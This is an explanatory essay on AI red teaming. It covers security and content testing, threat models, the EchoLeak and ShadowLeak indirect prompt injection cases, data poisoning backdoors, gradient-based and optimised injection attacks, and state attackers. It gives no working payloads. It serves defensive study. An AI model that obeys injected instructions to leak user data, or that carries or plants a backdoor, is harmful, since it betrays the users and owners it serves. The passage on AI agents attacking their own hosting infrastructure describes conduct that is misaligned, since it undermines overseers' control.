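# Red Teaming AI Systems: Security Testing, Content Testing and the Role of Outside Teams

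## What AI red teaming is and how it is divided

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. The red team, which may be made up of people or programs, reports its findings to the system's owner, who can then fix the faults. Developers such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic red team their models before release, and often bring in outsiders to do the same. The work varies widely between teams. Some testers try to steal private data through an assistant that can run code, while others ask an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries and count how many of each are women.

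### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers. Independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems and looked for weaknesses that needed repair.

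*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to apply red teaming to AI. It left open basic questions, such as which skills are needed to undermine an AI system and how far they overlap with the skills needed to build one. Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year. According to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team at first mostly looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that older machine-learning models would misread. Majumdar and colleagues report that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or computer security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise at the time.

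President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) then officially defined the practice in the US as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order's examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this differs greatly from the security sense, in which a red team imitates attackers against an organisation's defences. Under the order, the testing did not have to concern security or even be adversarial. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records that the government has rescinded the order, so the definition is no longer in force. A later order, Executive Order 14409, relies on a voluntary framework. Companies that join may face closer questions about their red teaming results, the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced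 Artificial Intelligence*.

Industry settled on a similarly broad definition. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, uses "red teaming" to cover the search for harmful capabilities and outputs as well as threats to infrastructure.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should be a branch of computer-security red teaming, mainly because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is a neural network or a badly configured server. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers described a team scanning its target or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. They also present the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other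 software and needs its own institutions for reporting flaws, since habits from security could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Sinha and colleagues seem right wherever there is an attacker to imitate. They are on weaker ground with the image generator. A user who asks for a picture of a boss and gets a stereotype has attacked nothing, and skill at imitating criminals would not have turned up the fault. (They do accept that some harms call for other expertise, such as that of psychologists.)

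Red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced it to testing finished models. They want red teams to ask, before anyone writes code, whether the problem needs AI at all. That is a sensible question, but they also propose that red teams follow a product from conception to retirement, which would be hard to distinguish from risk management.

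### Models, systems and the attacks on them

A model is the trained network, which takes an input and computes an output. A system is the model plus its filters, tools, data and interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model, and Bing Chat, the assistant Microsoft built on it, was a system.

Testing a model does not replace testing the application built on it, or vice versa. In the Frontier Model Forum's account of the Bing Chat work, more than 20 specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's protections, to learn what could go wrong. More than 50 then tested the application in weekly rounds with the protections switched on. They started with a list of risks from the raw model and still found new ones. Google Cloud places the vast majority of AI security issues at the stage where a developer builds the model into a product and gives it the ability to act. The possible harm also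 depends on how the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records, where a mistake could do far more damage.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training or filters should block. Microsoft's testers found one in a model that reads text and images. The model usually refused illegal requests that were typed, but often complied when the instructions appeared as words inside a picture.

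In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads while working, and the model follows them. For example, a scammer might send an email containing hidden text that makes the recipient's mail assistant display a malicious link. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Indirect prompt injection works because language models cannot reliably separate their instructions from the data they are processing. Microsoft calls this attack cross-prompt injection.

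A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, against what and with what result. For the mail assistant, it could be that a scammer who can only send email uses hidden text to make the assistant show its owner a link that installs malware. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists the threat model among the things an organisation should settle for any red teaming exercise, along with the artefact under test, the type of vulnerability and the criteria for success. Without a threat model, testers can waste a lot of effort. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks that hide a request in an encoding. A large model may decode the request and follow it, but a small model may be unable to decode it, so there is little point in testing the small one that way. They advise starting with the possible real-world harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker could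 take.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone can run on a model and score the same way each time. Developers run routine evaluations of this kind before and after launch. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) distinguishes evaluations, which deal primarily with known risks, from red teaming, which deals with both known and unknown ones. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described red teaming as "unstructured, adversarial testing". The 2023 order called it a "structured testing effort", but the two adjectives probably apply to different parts of the work. A red team can have a defined target, a deadline and a report to write, and still choose each attempt based on the results of the last one.

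Open-ended red teaming can investigate harms that benchmarks miss because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already thought of. The persuasive abilities of newer models seemed to pose a new kind of harm. Microsoft's red team jailbroke a language model, gave it information about persuasion tactics and connected it to speech software, so that it could hold a scam conversation aloud from start to finish. Such a demonstration shows that a harm is possible, but not how common it would be or which of two models is safer. Benchmarks are much better suited to comparisons because they put every model through the same items.

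The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds faults in both benchmarks and red teaming. Benchmark scores tend to bunch near the top until the test no longer distinguishes between models, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Red teams can adapt to the system they are testing and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. But their results depend on the team's members, instructions and number of attack rounds, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

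In practice, red teaming supplies material for benchmarks. Examples from the weekly Bing Chat rounds became starting points for larger measurement datasets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. The same paper observes that automation has made red teaming and benchmarking harder to tell apart. A program that runs thousands of attacks on a model and reports the share that succeed, called the attack success rate, produces something very like a benchmark score. One reasonable way to distinguish the two is by whether the attacks change in response to the target. By that test, a fixed set of last year's jailbreaks replayed against each new model is a benchmark, even if a red team runs it.

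### Four layers that overlap

Google's 2025 report divides red teaming into four layers. Security-focused red teaming simulates an attacker who wants to steal data, gain access or misuse the system's powers. Content-focused red teaming tests whether a system produces harmful, illegal or biased output for hostile or ordinary users. External red teaming brings in people from outside the company through live hacking events, research grants, challenges and rewards for reporting flaws. AI-assisted red teaming uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in other AI systems. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending email or running code. Google has separate teams for security and content, and the content team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

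Of the four labels, "security-focused" and "content-focused" describe the goal of a test, "external" describes who carries it out, and "AI-assisted" describes the method, so one exercise can carry several labels. When Google uses automated attacks to test how well its Gemini model resists indirect prompt injection, the work is both security-focused and AI-assisted. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, whose expertise included cybersecurity, fairness, education and healthcare, to test GPT-4. That exercise was external and covered both security and content. An outside firm that used its own attack program to test a chatbot's hate speech filter would be doing external, AI-assisted, content-focused red teaming.

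A developer can therefore truthfully claim all four layers in its safety report and still leave large gaps between them. For instance, all its outside testers might work on content, while only employees attack the system as a thief would.

Security and content are goals, and the same technique can serve either one. A tester may use a jailbreak to obtain hateful text, which is a content failure, or as a step toward someone's private files, which is a security failure. Microsoft makes nearly the same division under the names "security" and "safety".

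### A common form for findings

Teams with such different goals need a shared way to record their findings. Microsoft's red team uses a five-part scheme, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed from work on more than 100 products. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The third part covers tactics, which are the broad stages of an attack, and techniques, which are the methods used to achieve each stage, along with a procedure for others to reproduce the result. Where possible, the team matches these tactics and techniques to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, and to ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

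Three of Microsoft's examples look like this in the scheme:

| Part | Mail assistant | Voice scam | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's email | Advanced language model | Text-to-image generator |
| Actor | Scammer | Scammer | Average user |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection in an email | Jailbreak, then a link to speech software | Ordinary requests that leave gender open |
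| Weakness | Model confuses instructions with data | Insufficient safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware | Financial loss or identity theft | Images that may reinforce gender stereotypes |

Microsoft's testers gave the image generator prompts that mentioned, for example, a secretary or a boss without specifying a gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. This case has no attacker, which the scheme allows because it does not assume that the actor means harm. In another exercise, the testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would answer.

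Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. That seems right, because the ordinary user isn't expecting hateful text, unlike someone who has worked for an hour to get it out of a chatbot. They add that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes an adversary.

Distinguishing a weakness from its impact helps with repairs. An owner who cannot stop the mail assistant's model from confusing instructions with data may still be able to block the links it displays. This removes much of the harm, even though the weakness remains.

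The scheme fits less well when the AI system itself is the source of the trouble. Microsoft defines the actor as one or more people, but an AI agent might pursue something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Sinha and colleagues note that the software then takes the place of the adversary, and they compare it to an insider who already has legitimate access. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks like theirs are often too restrictive, and they encourage other red teams to treat the parts of their scheme as modules.

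## Security-focused testing of the whole system

In a security-focused exercise, the red team plays an attacker with a particular goal and tries to reach it by the easiest route. Google's security staff keep the term "red teaming" for such end-to-end simulations. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, distinguish it from "adversarial testing", in which engineers attack a single part of a system, for instance by looking for prompts that make its language model misbehave.

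### The stages of a simulated attack

An exercise starts with a harmful outcome, such as the theft of a company's internal documents. The team then decides who would want to cause it. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, Google's AI red team first settles who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The candidates include state hackers, criminals, activists and malicious employees. To keep the choice realistic, the team draws on threat intelligence, which is information that Google's analysts gather about what real attackers are doing. Attacks on AI systems have been rare so far, so there is less of this information than for other software. The team therefore also reads new research and works out which published attacks would be practical against Google's products.

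Next, the testers map what the system can read and what it can do. They need to know which of its sources an outsider can write to. For example, anyone who has the address can send email to an inbox. They also need to know what private data the system can reach and how that data could get out.

Fabian and Rosenblatt find that looking for a weakness in an AI system is more like social engineering (tricking people) than conventional hacking. An ordinary software exploit works the same way every time, but a model may refuse a request once and comply on the next attempt. Testers keep varying their attempts until they find where the model starts to go wrong.

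A single weakness often gets an attacker only part of the way, so testers combine several. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a three-step Microsoft operation. The testers first used prompt injections in a less common language to find out which internal functions the system had. An indirect prompt injection then made the system write a script that called those functions, and running the script sent out private user data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand. Google's AI red team sometimes needs the traditional red team to break into an internal system before it can reach the AI system.

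The team then has to demonstrate the harm without causing it. Google's testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They may not touch real customer data, even if they find a way to reach it, so they set up fake accounts and attack those.

The last step is to check whether the defenders, known as the blue team, noticed the attack. Google's testers log everything they do and later compare the log with what the blue team detected. During the exercise, the log also helps the blue team tell the testers apart from real intruders. If the blue team detected nothing, the testers have found a gap in the monitoring as well as a way into the system. Fabian and Rosenblatt also warn that attackers who use AI move so fast that the data may be gone before an alarm reaches a human analyst.

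### A hidden instruction in an email

Microsoft's five-part scheme used a hypothetical mail assistant as an example. In January 2025, the month Bullwinkel and colleagues published the scheme, the security firm Aim Security found a real case in a Microsoft product. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in enough detail to fill in each part of the scheme.

The system was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. It had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and browser rules that limited which web addresses the page could contact.

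The attacker was an outsider who could not log in to Copilot, had no accomplice in the company, and could only send an employee an email.

The main technique was indirect prompt injection. The email would sit in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents. Copilot would then follow the instructions hidden in the email and put confidential details into its answer, in a form that the employee's software would send to the attacker. The attacker used the other techniques to get around the defences.

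The underlying weakness was that the model could not keep instructions apart from data. The classifier also missed the email, the filter missed one kind of link, Copilot's interface loaded outside content without waiting for a click, and a trusted Microsoft service could relay the request past the browser rules.

The flaw could have let an attacker steal anything that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025 and knew of no customer who had been attacked.

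EchoLeak is a good argument for testing whole systems. A tester who found only that the classifier sometimes missed an injection could reasonably have called this minor, since the link filter and the browser rules backed it up. The danger became clear only when someone tried to get past all of these defenses in sequence.

EchoLeak was less new than Reddy and Gujral suggest. They call it the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from an AI product in use, and say such attacks had largely been considered theoretical. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, that collected sensitive information from the victim's inbox and hid it in a link. The victim had to click the link, a step that EchoLeak removed. No criminal is known to have used the EchoLeak flaw, so "weaponized" is also a strong word for it.

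Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. On this assumption, the map of what the system can read and do shows most of the danger before anyone has written an injection. The assistants in Google's office software have the same problem. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from.

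### An outdated video component

Microsoft's testers also examined an AI application that processes video. Its security flaw was in an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files, rather than in the model. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. By uploading a specially made video file, an attacker could potentially have reached internal resources and gained higher privileges.

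Testers who only typed prompts into the application would never have found this, and a safer model would not have removed it. The same is true of a flaw that other researchers found in the way GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their replies. The replies were encrypted, but an eavesdropper could work out much of the text from the lengths of the pieces in which it was sent. Fabian and Crisp predicted in 2023 that most real attacks on AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats.

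EchoLeak falls between the two kinds. The model gathered the confidential data, but ordinary web software sent it outside the company. A red team with expertise in only AI models or only web software might have missed half of the attack.

### Training data, model weights and the attack catalogues

Some targets exist only in AI systems, such as the data a model learns from. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model later behaves. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. Fabian and Crisp imagine a student who gets access to an essay-grading model and trains it a little further, so that any essay containing the word "Serendipity" receives the top grade. The developers had protected the model against prompt injection but had forgotten to restrict who could alter it. Poisoned data could plant a similar rule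 without direct access to the model. Attackers can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model file and wait for someone to download and run it, so a red team should treat such files as software.

Training data can also leak, because models memorise some of it. Fabian and Crisp cite researchers who had a language model generate a large amount of text, then used a statistical method to pick out passages the model had probably memorised. The researchers recovered the names, addresses and phone numbers of several people, even though this information appeared only once in the training data. The risk is greatest when the data is private. For instance, a model trained on a company's email might complete a sentence about a colleague's absences by mentioning the colleague's job interviews.

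The third target is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them gets a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training. The thief would then have a permanent copy with no restrictions, whereas a jailbreak gives an attacker only some forbidden output. To test whether the weights can be stolen, a red team has to attack the developer's servers and staff, and may hardly use the model at all.

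Microsoft's red team uses both of MITRE's catalogues. It labelled all three techniques in the video case with entries from ATT&CK, and used ATLAS, the AI catalogue, for jailbreaks and prompt injections. An attack like EchoLeak needs entries from both. Defenders can also use a catalogue to check whether they would detect each technique in it.

An entry in ATLAS does not mean that criminals use the technique. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed case studies of supposedly real attacks, most of them from ATLAS. In some, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Gekker and colleagues would rather expand the existing catalogues' coverage of attacks on weights and training systems than set up rival catalogues. This seems sensible because real attackers move freely between AI and ordinary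 software.

### When the system can act

An assistant that only writes text can leak secrets or mislead its user, but an agent can do damage directly. Fabian and Rosenblatt's examples are an agent that can unlock the front door and one that can order food. They consider prompt injection a much greater risk now that agents carry out long business tasks, because the same agent may read sensitive data and take critical actions.

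An agent is in one way a harder target than a chatbot, because the attacker must get it to use the right tool with the right details, such as the correct account number, and not just agree to help. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. After each run, AgentDojo checks whether the email was sent or the money transferred, so an attack does not count as successful if the agent only claims to have acted. Hofer and colleagues also found that an injection developed on several sample tasks often worked on new tasks, so an attacker may not need to know what the victim will ask the agent to do.

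Agents can also make an attack harder to notice. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent while it was connected to a Gmail account. They hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to an outside web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the victim's browser and company computers might have no record of the request, because the agent made it from the provider's servers. A company that reviewed only its own logs after such an exercise could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. Each step was also normal for a research agent, which is supposed to read mail and visit websites.

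The AI agent itself may be the attacker. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

### Simple attacks and optimised ones

One lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". A gradient here measures how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the output the attacker wants. The best-known gradient-based method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), attaches a string of filler to the attack, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each piece of the string, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. It looks for the string x that maximises P(y | c, x), where c is the rest of the input and y is the desired output, such as a reply that begins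 by agreeing to help. This takes a lot of computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put it at 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, for a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

Microsoft argues against relying on such methods for mostly practical reasons. They are expensive and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. They also target only the model, when another part of the system may be the easiest way in. Real attackers seem to manage without them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing pages that had fooled a commercial machine-learning detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

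The phishing study is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces some of its counts, including 20 pages with cropping and 8 with background patterns, but adds that nobody can confirm what the attackers intended. Outside researchers had no access to the detector, so they could not check whether these tricks fooled it.

Other sources also report little evidence of sophisticated attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that Google had searched a public archive of web pages for prompt injections and found nothing particularly sophisticated, although malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and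 February 2026. The search left out social media, and articles about prompt injection caused a great many false alarms.

In laboratory tests, hand-written attacks do much worse than optimised ones. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on two of Google's Gemini models, made without access to their weights. The researchers misused a service that lets customers train a model further on their own data. The service reported how far the model was from a desired answer, which was enough to guide a search for effective injections. Hand-written injections succeeded 27.5% of the time on one model and 42.5% on the other, compared with about 65% and 82% for the optimised versions.

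As a control in the same experiment, Labunets and colleagues replaced the service's signal with random numbers and left everything else unchanged. The success rates still rose to 43.8% and 61.3%, so a little under half of the improvement came from trying many variants and keeping the best. Google restricted the service in April 2025, and both models are now old.

Attackers with full access can do more. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues broke two published defences against prompt injection, with success rates of up to 70%. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new gradient-based attack methods. The best of these succeeded every time against a model trained to resist injections, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. But the attack only had to make the model print one particular word, which is presumably much easier than getting an agent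 to transfer money.

Gradient-based attacks such as GCG are much less attractive when the target is an agent. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG to a search in which one language model writes an injection in plain English and revises it based on the target's response. On a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. Strings that GCG had developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5, and the search succeeded only about 5% of the time when run directly on GPT-5.

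Other methods that don't need the target model's gradients also beat fixed, hand-written attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model to write injections, which succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that a method using only the models' text replies raised success rates on five models from 23–42% to 55–88%.

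These results support Microsoft on gradients but not on simplicity in general. A systematic search clearly beats a fixed list of old attacks. What nobody has shown is that gradients beat skilled people. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable, although their own got past one defence 96% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69% and human testers in all of them. (The humans were competing as a crowd, in a contest with more than 500 participants, so this says little about a single tester.)

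A red team that took Microsoft's advice to mean replaying well-known tricks would repeat a common mistake in research. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used optimisation, while researchers still tested defences mainly against hand-written templates. Starting with simple attacks is still good advice for a product that runs on the company's own servers and whose likely attackers are mostly criminals. It is much less safe for a model whose weights are public or stolen, since anyone who has the weights can compute gradients on it.

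### State attackers

*AI Security Priorities*, which Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, finds that hostile governments are among the most likely to steal model weights, and that the red teaming AI companies can buy does not fully represent them. The paper uses a scale of attackers on which OC3 means persistent groups without state backing, OC4 means leading institutions with strong hacking abilities, and OC5 means states with very large resources. Outside security firms can generally imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5 attackers, and there is no common standard for what an OC5 test should include.

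The finding rests on expert judgement, since nobody outside government can easily measure a red team against a state's secret capabilities. Gekker and two other authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. More than 20 leaders and experts helped rank the priorities. Standards for top-level red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The experts may see them more as a cheap improvement than an urgent one.

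Simulating an attack by a state would require unusual permissions. Gekker and colleagues propose giving testers an insider's login details, entry to the buildings, full knowledge of the system and the kind of network access that an undiscovered software flaw might provide. This would replace the spying that a real state could spend years on. The testers would also need permission to use malware and to deceive staff, sometimes without the security team's knowledge. The work could take years of expert time, and few people have the skills for it.

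Google's red team simulates nation states, among other attackers. But its testers may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and they must leave other companies' systems alone. A foreign intelligence service would not feel bound by either rule. Giving the testers an insider's login partly makes up for this. It lets them find out how much damage a bribed employee could do, but not how hard it would be to find an employee who would take a bribe.

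## Content-focused testing of what a system produces

A content-focused red team checks a system's output against the owner's rules about harm, and its findings are harder to assess than security findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. But when a chatbot writes something that seems hateful, testers may disagree about whether it is, and they may not know why the chatbot wrote it, how often it would do it again, or which other prompts would have the same effect.

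### From a written policy to a probe

Content testing starts with a list of harm categories, which testers often take from somebody else. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of red teaming prompts. Ten of them reused existing sets, and they often took over the definitions of harm that came with them. One interviewee deleted 100 copyright prompts from a well-known set because he disagreed with the labels. A researcher in Israel, who was building a set about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Each choice may be defensible, but a developer who later runs the set and gets a score is unlikely to know about them.

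Some testers choose their categories in advance, while others collect conversations first and sort them afterwards. One interviewee started with 22 fixed categories, while another read real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and then sorted them into six types. A fixed list helps testers work systematically, but it can miss harms that nobody thought to list.

Next, the testers write probes, inputs that test whether the system breaks a rule. Meier-Hellstern (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, distinguishes explicit probes, which are clearly designed to produce an unsafe output, from implicit probes, which look innocent but lead to a harmful one. Asking for an insult about a nationality is explicit, and asking for a picture of a boss is implicit.

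Most of the interviewees' probes were single messages, and only three of the 22 interviewees studied longer conversations. But a user who hides their purpose over several turns may get instructions that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some didn't explain what counted as harmful. To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each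 version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included an explicit definition of the harm. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target both worked better than moderately specific ones. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment shows this only indirectly, because a team that knows exactly which harm to look for may have a high success rate but narrow coverage. The experiment also used a program as the attacker, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

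### Why testers repeat the same prompt

A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that it handles the prompt reliably. If a prompt causes a failure with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A failure that occurs 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of appearing in 50 tries. Even 50 good answers in a row don't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

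Some harms appear only as a pattern across many outputs. A single image of a male boss and a female secretary breaks no rule, so Microsoft's test of an image generator ran each prompt 50 times. One prompt described a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduce four of the images but give no counts, so the case illustrates the method but does not show how biased the generator was.

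Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one. A generator that was equally likely to draw a man or a woman would produce between 36% and 64% women in about 19 out of 20 tests of this size. The testers also need a standard of fairness. The owner might want equal numbers of men and women, or the proportions found in real offices, and the same 50 images could meet one standard and fail the other.

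### Hostile users and ordinary users

A hostile user tries to get around a system's protections, for instance with a jailbreak or by swapping characters in a forbidden word, while an ordinary user encounters harmful output by accident. Microsoft considers the accident probably worse, even if the output is identical. The ordinary user's surprise is one reason to agree. Ordinary users also far outnumber attackers, and a filter that looks for suspicious requests won't flag an innocent one.

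Still, whether accidental or deliberate exposure is worse depends on how the content does harm. Abuse or encouragement to self-harm hurts the person who reads it, so accidental exposure is worse. Instructions for making a weapon do harm when somebody uses them, and a person who comes across them by chance is much less likely to use them than one who went looking.

A system may harm users who do nothing unusual. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A red team that only tried to provoke racist statements could easily miss this bias.

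Microsoft's testers played distressed users in conversations that each lasted several turns. They expressed depressive thoughts, asked for mental health advice or said they intended to harm themselves. A bad reply may contain nothing a filter would recognise, because it might just be cold or agree too readily with a despairing user.

To make the judgements less subjective, Microsoft's team began writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe scenarios for testers to act out, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the harm each could do to the user, in order of severity. They were unfinished when Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote about them in January 2025, and the paper gives no results from the conversations.

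A content test has to specify who the user is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees often did not specify "risk for whom" and tested for a generic population. The same reply about dieting might be harmless to most adults but dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder.

### The crowd study of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early large study of content-focused red teaming from Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, who made 38,961 attacks on chat assistants. The workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and chose their own topics. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful".

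After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure. The choices also provided training data for a second model, called a preference model, which learned to score how harmful a reply was. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The assistants came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, or weights, and there were four types of each:

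- a plain language model with one sample conversation to imitate
- the same model with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful, a method called rejection sampling
- a model trained to get good scores from the preference model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback

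Only the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The 14 sample conversations had seemed effective in the team's earlier benchmark, which used fixed prompts, but they gave no clear protection under red teaming. Rejection sampling made the models hardest to attack overall, but Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these models tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

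The number of attacks makes the study look broader than it was. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template to request insults about one group after another. Nobody tried to get malicious code from the models, even though the models were trained partly on code. Asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that Anthropic's own staff found in informal testing, was also missing from the crowd's data.

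### Scoring the request and the answer separately

The models in that study are long obsolete, and some testers now use much more detailed rules. Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, published its rules for hacking requests in November 2026. Although the subject is security, this is content-focused testing because it examines what help the model gives a user, not whether anyone can break into the model's own system.

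*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains why the topic of a request is a poor guide to its harm. A port scanner, for example, is a program that finds open entry points on a network. A security team uses one to close those entry points, and a criminal uses one to get in. Graders who scored by topic would have to condemn both uses or allow both.

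Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. The first is for what the user asked for, and graders decide it from the prompt alone, before they see the reply, because a dangerous reply would make the same prompt look more malicious than a harmless one would. The second is for how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, which graders estimate by considering what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code still needs a target, while one who gets only an explanation must also write the code.

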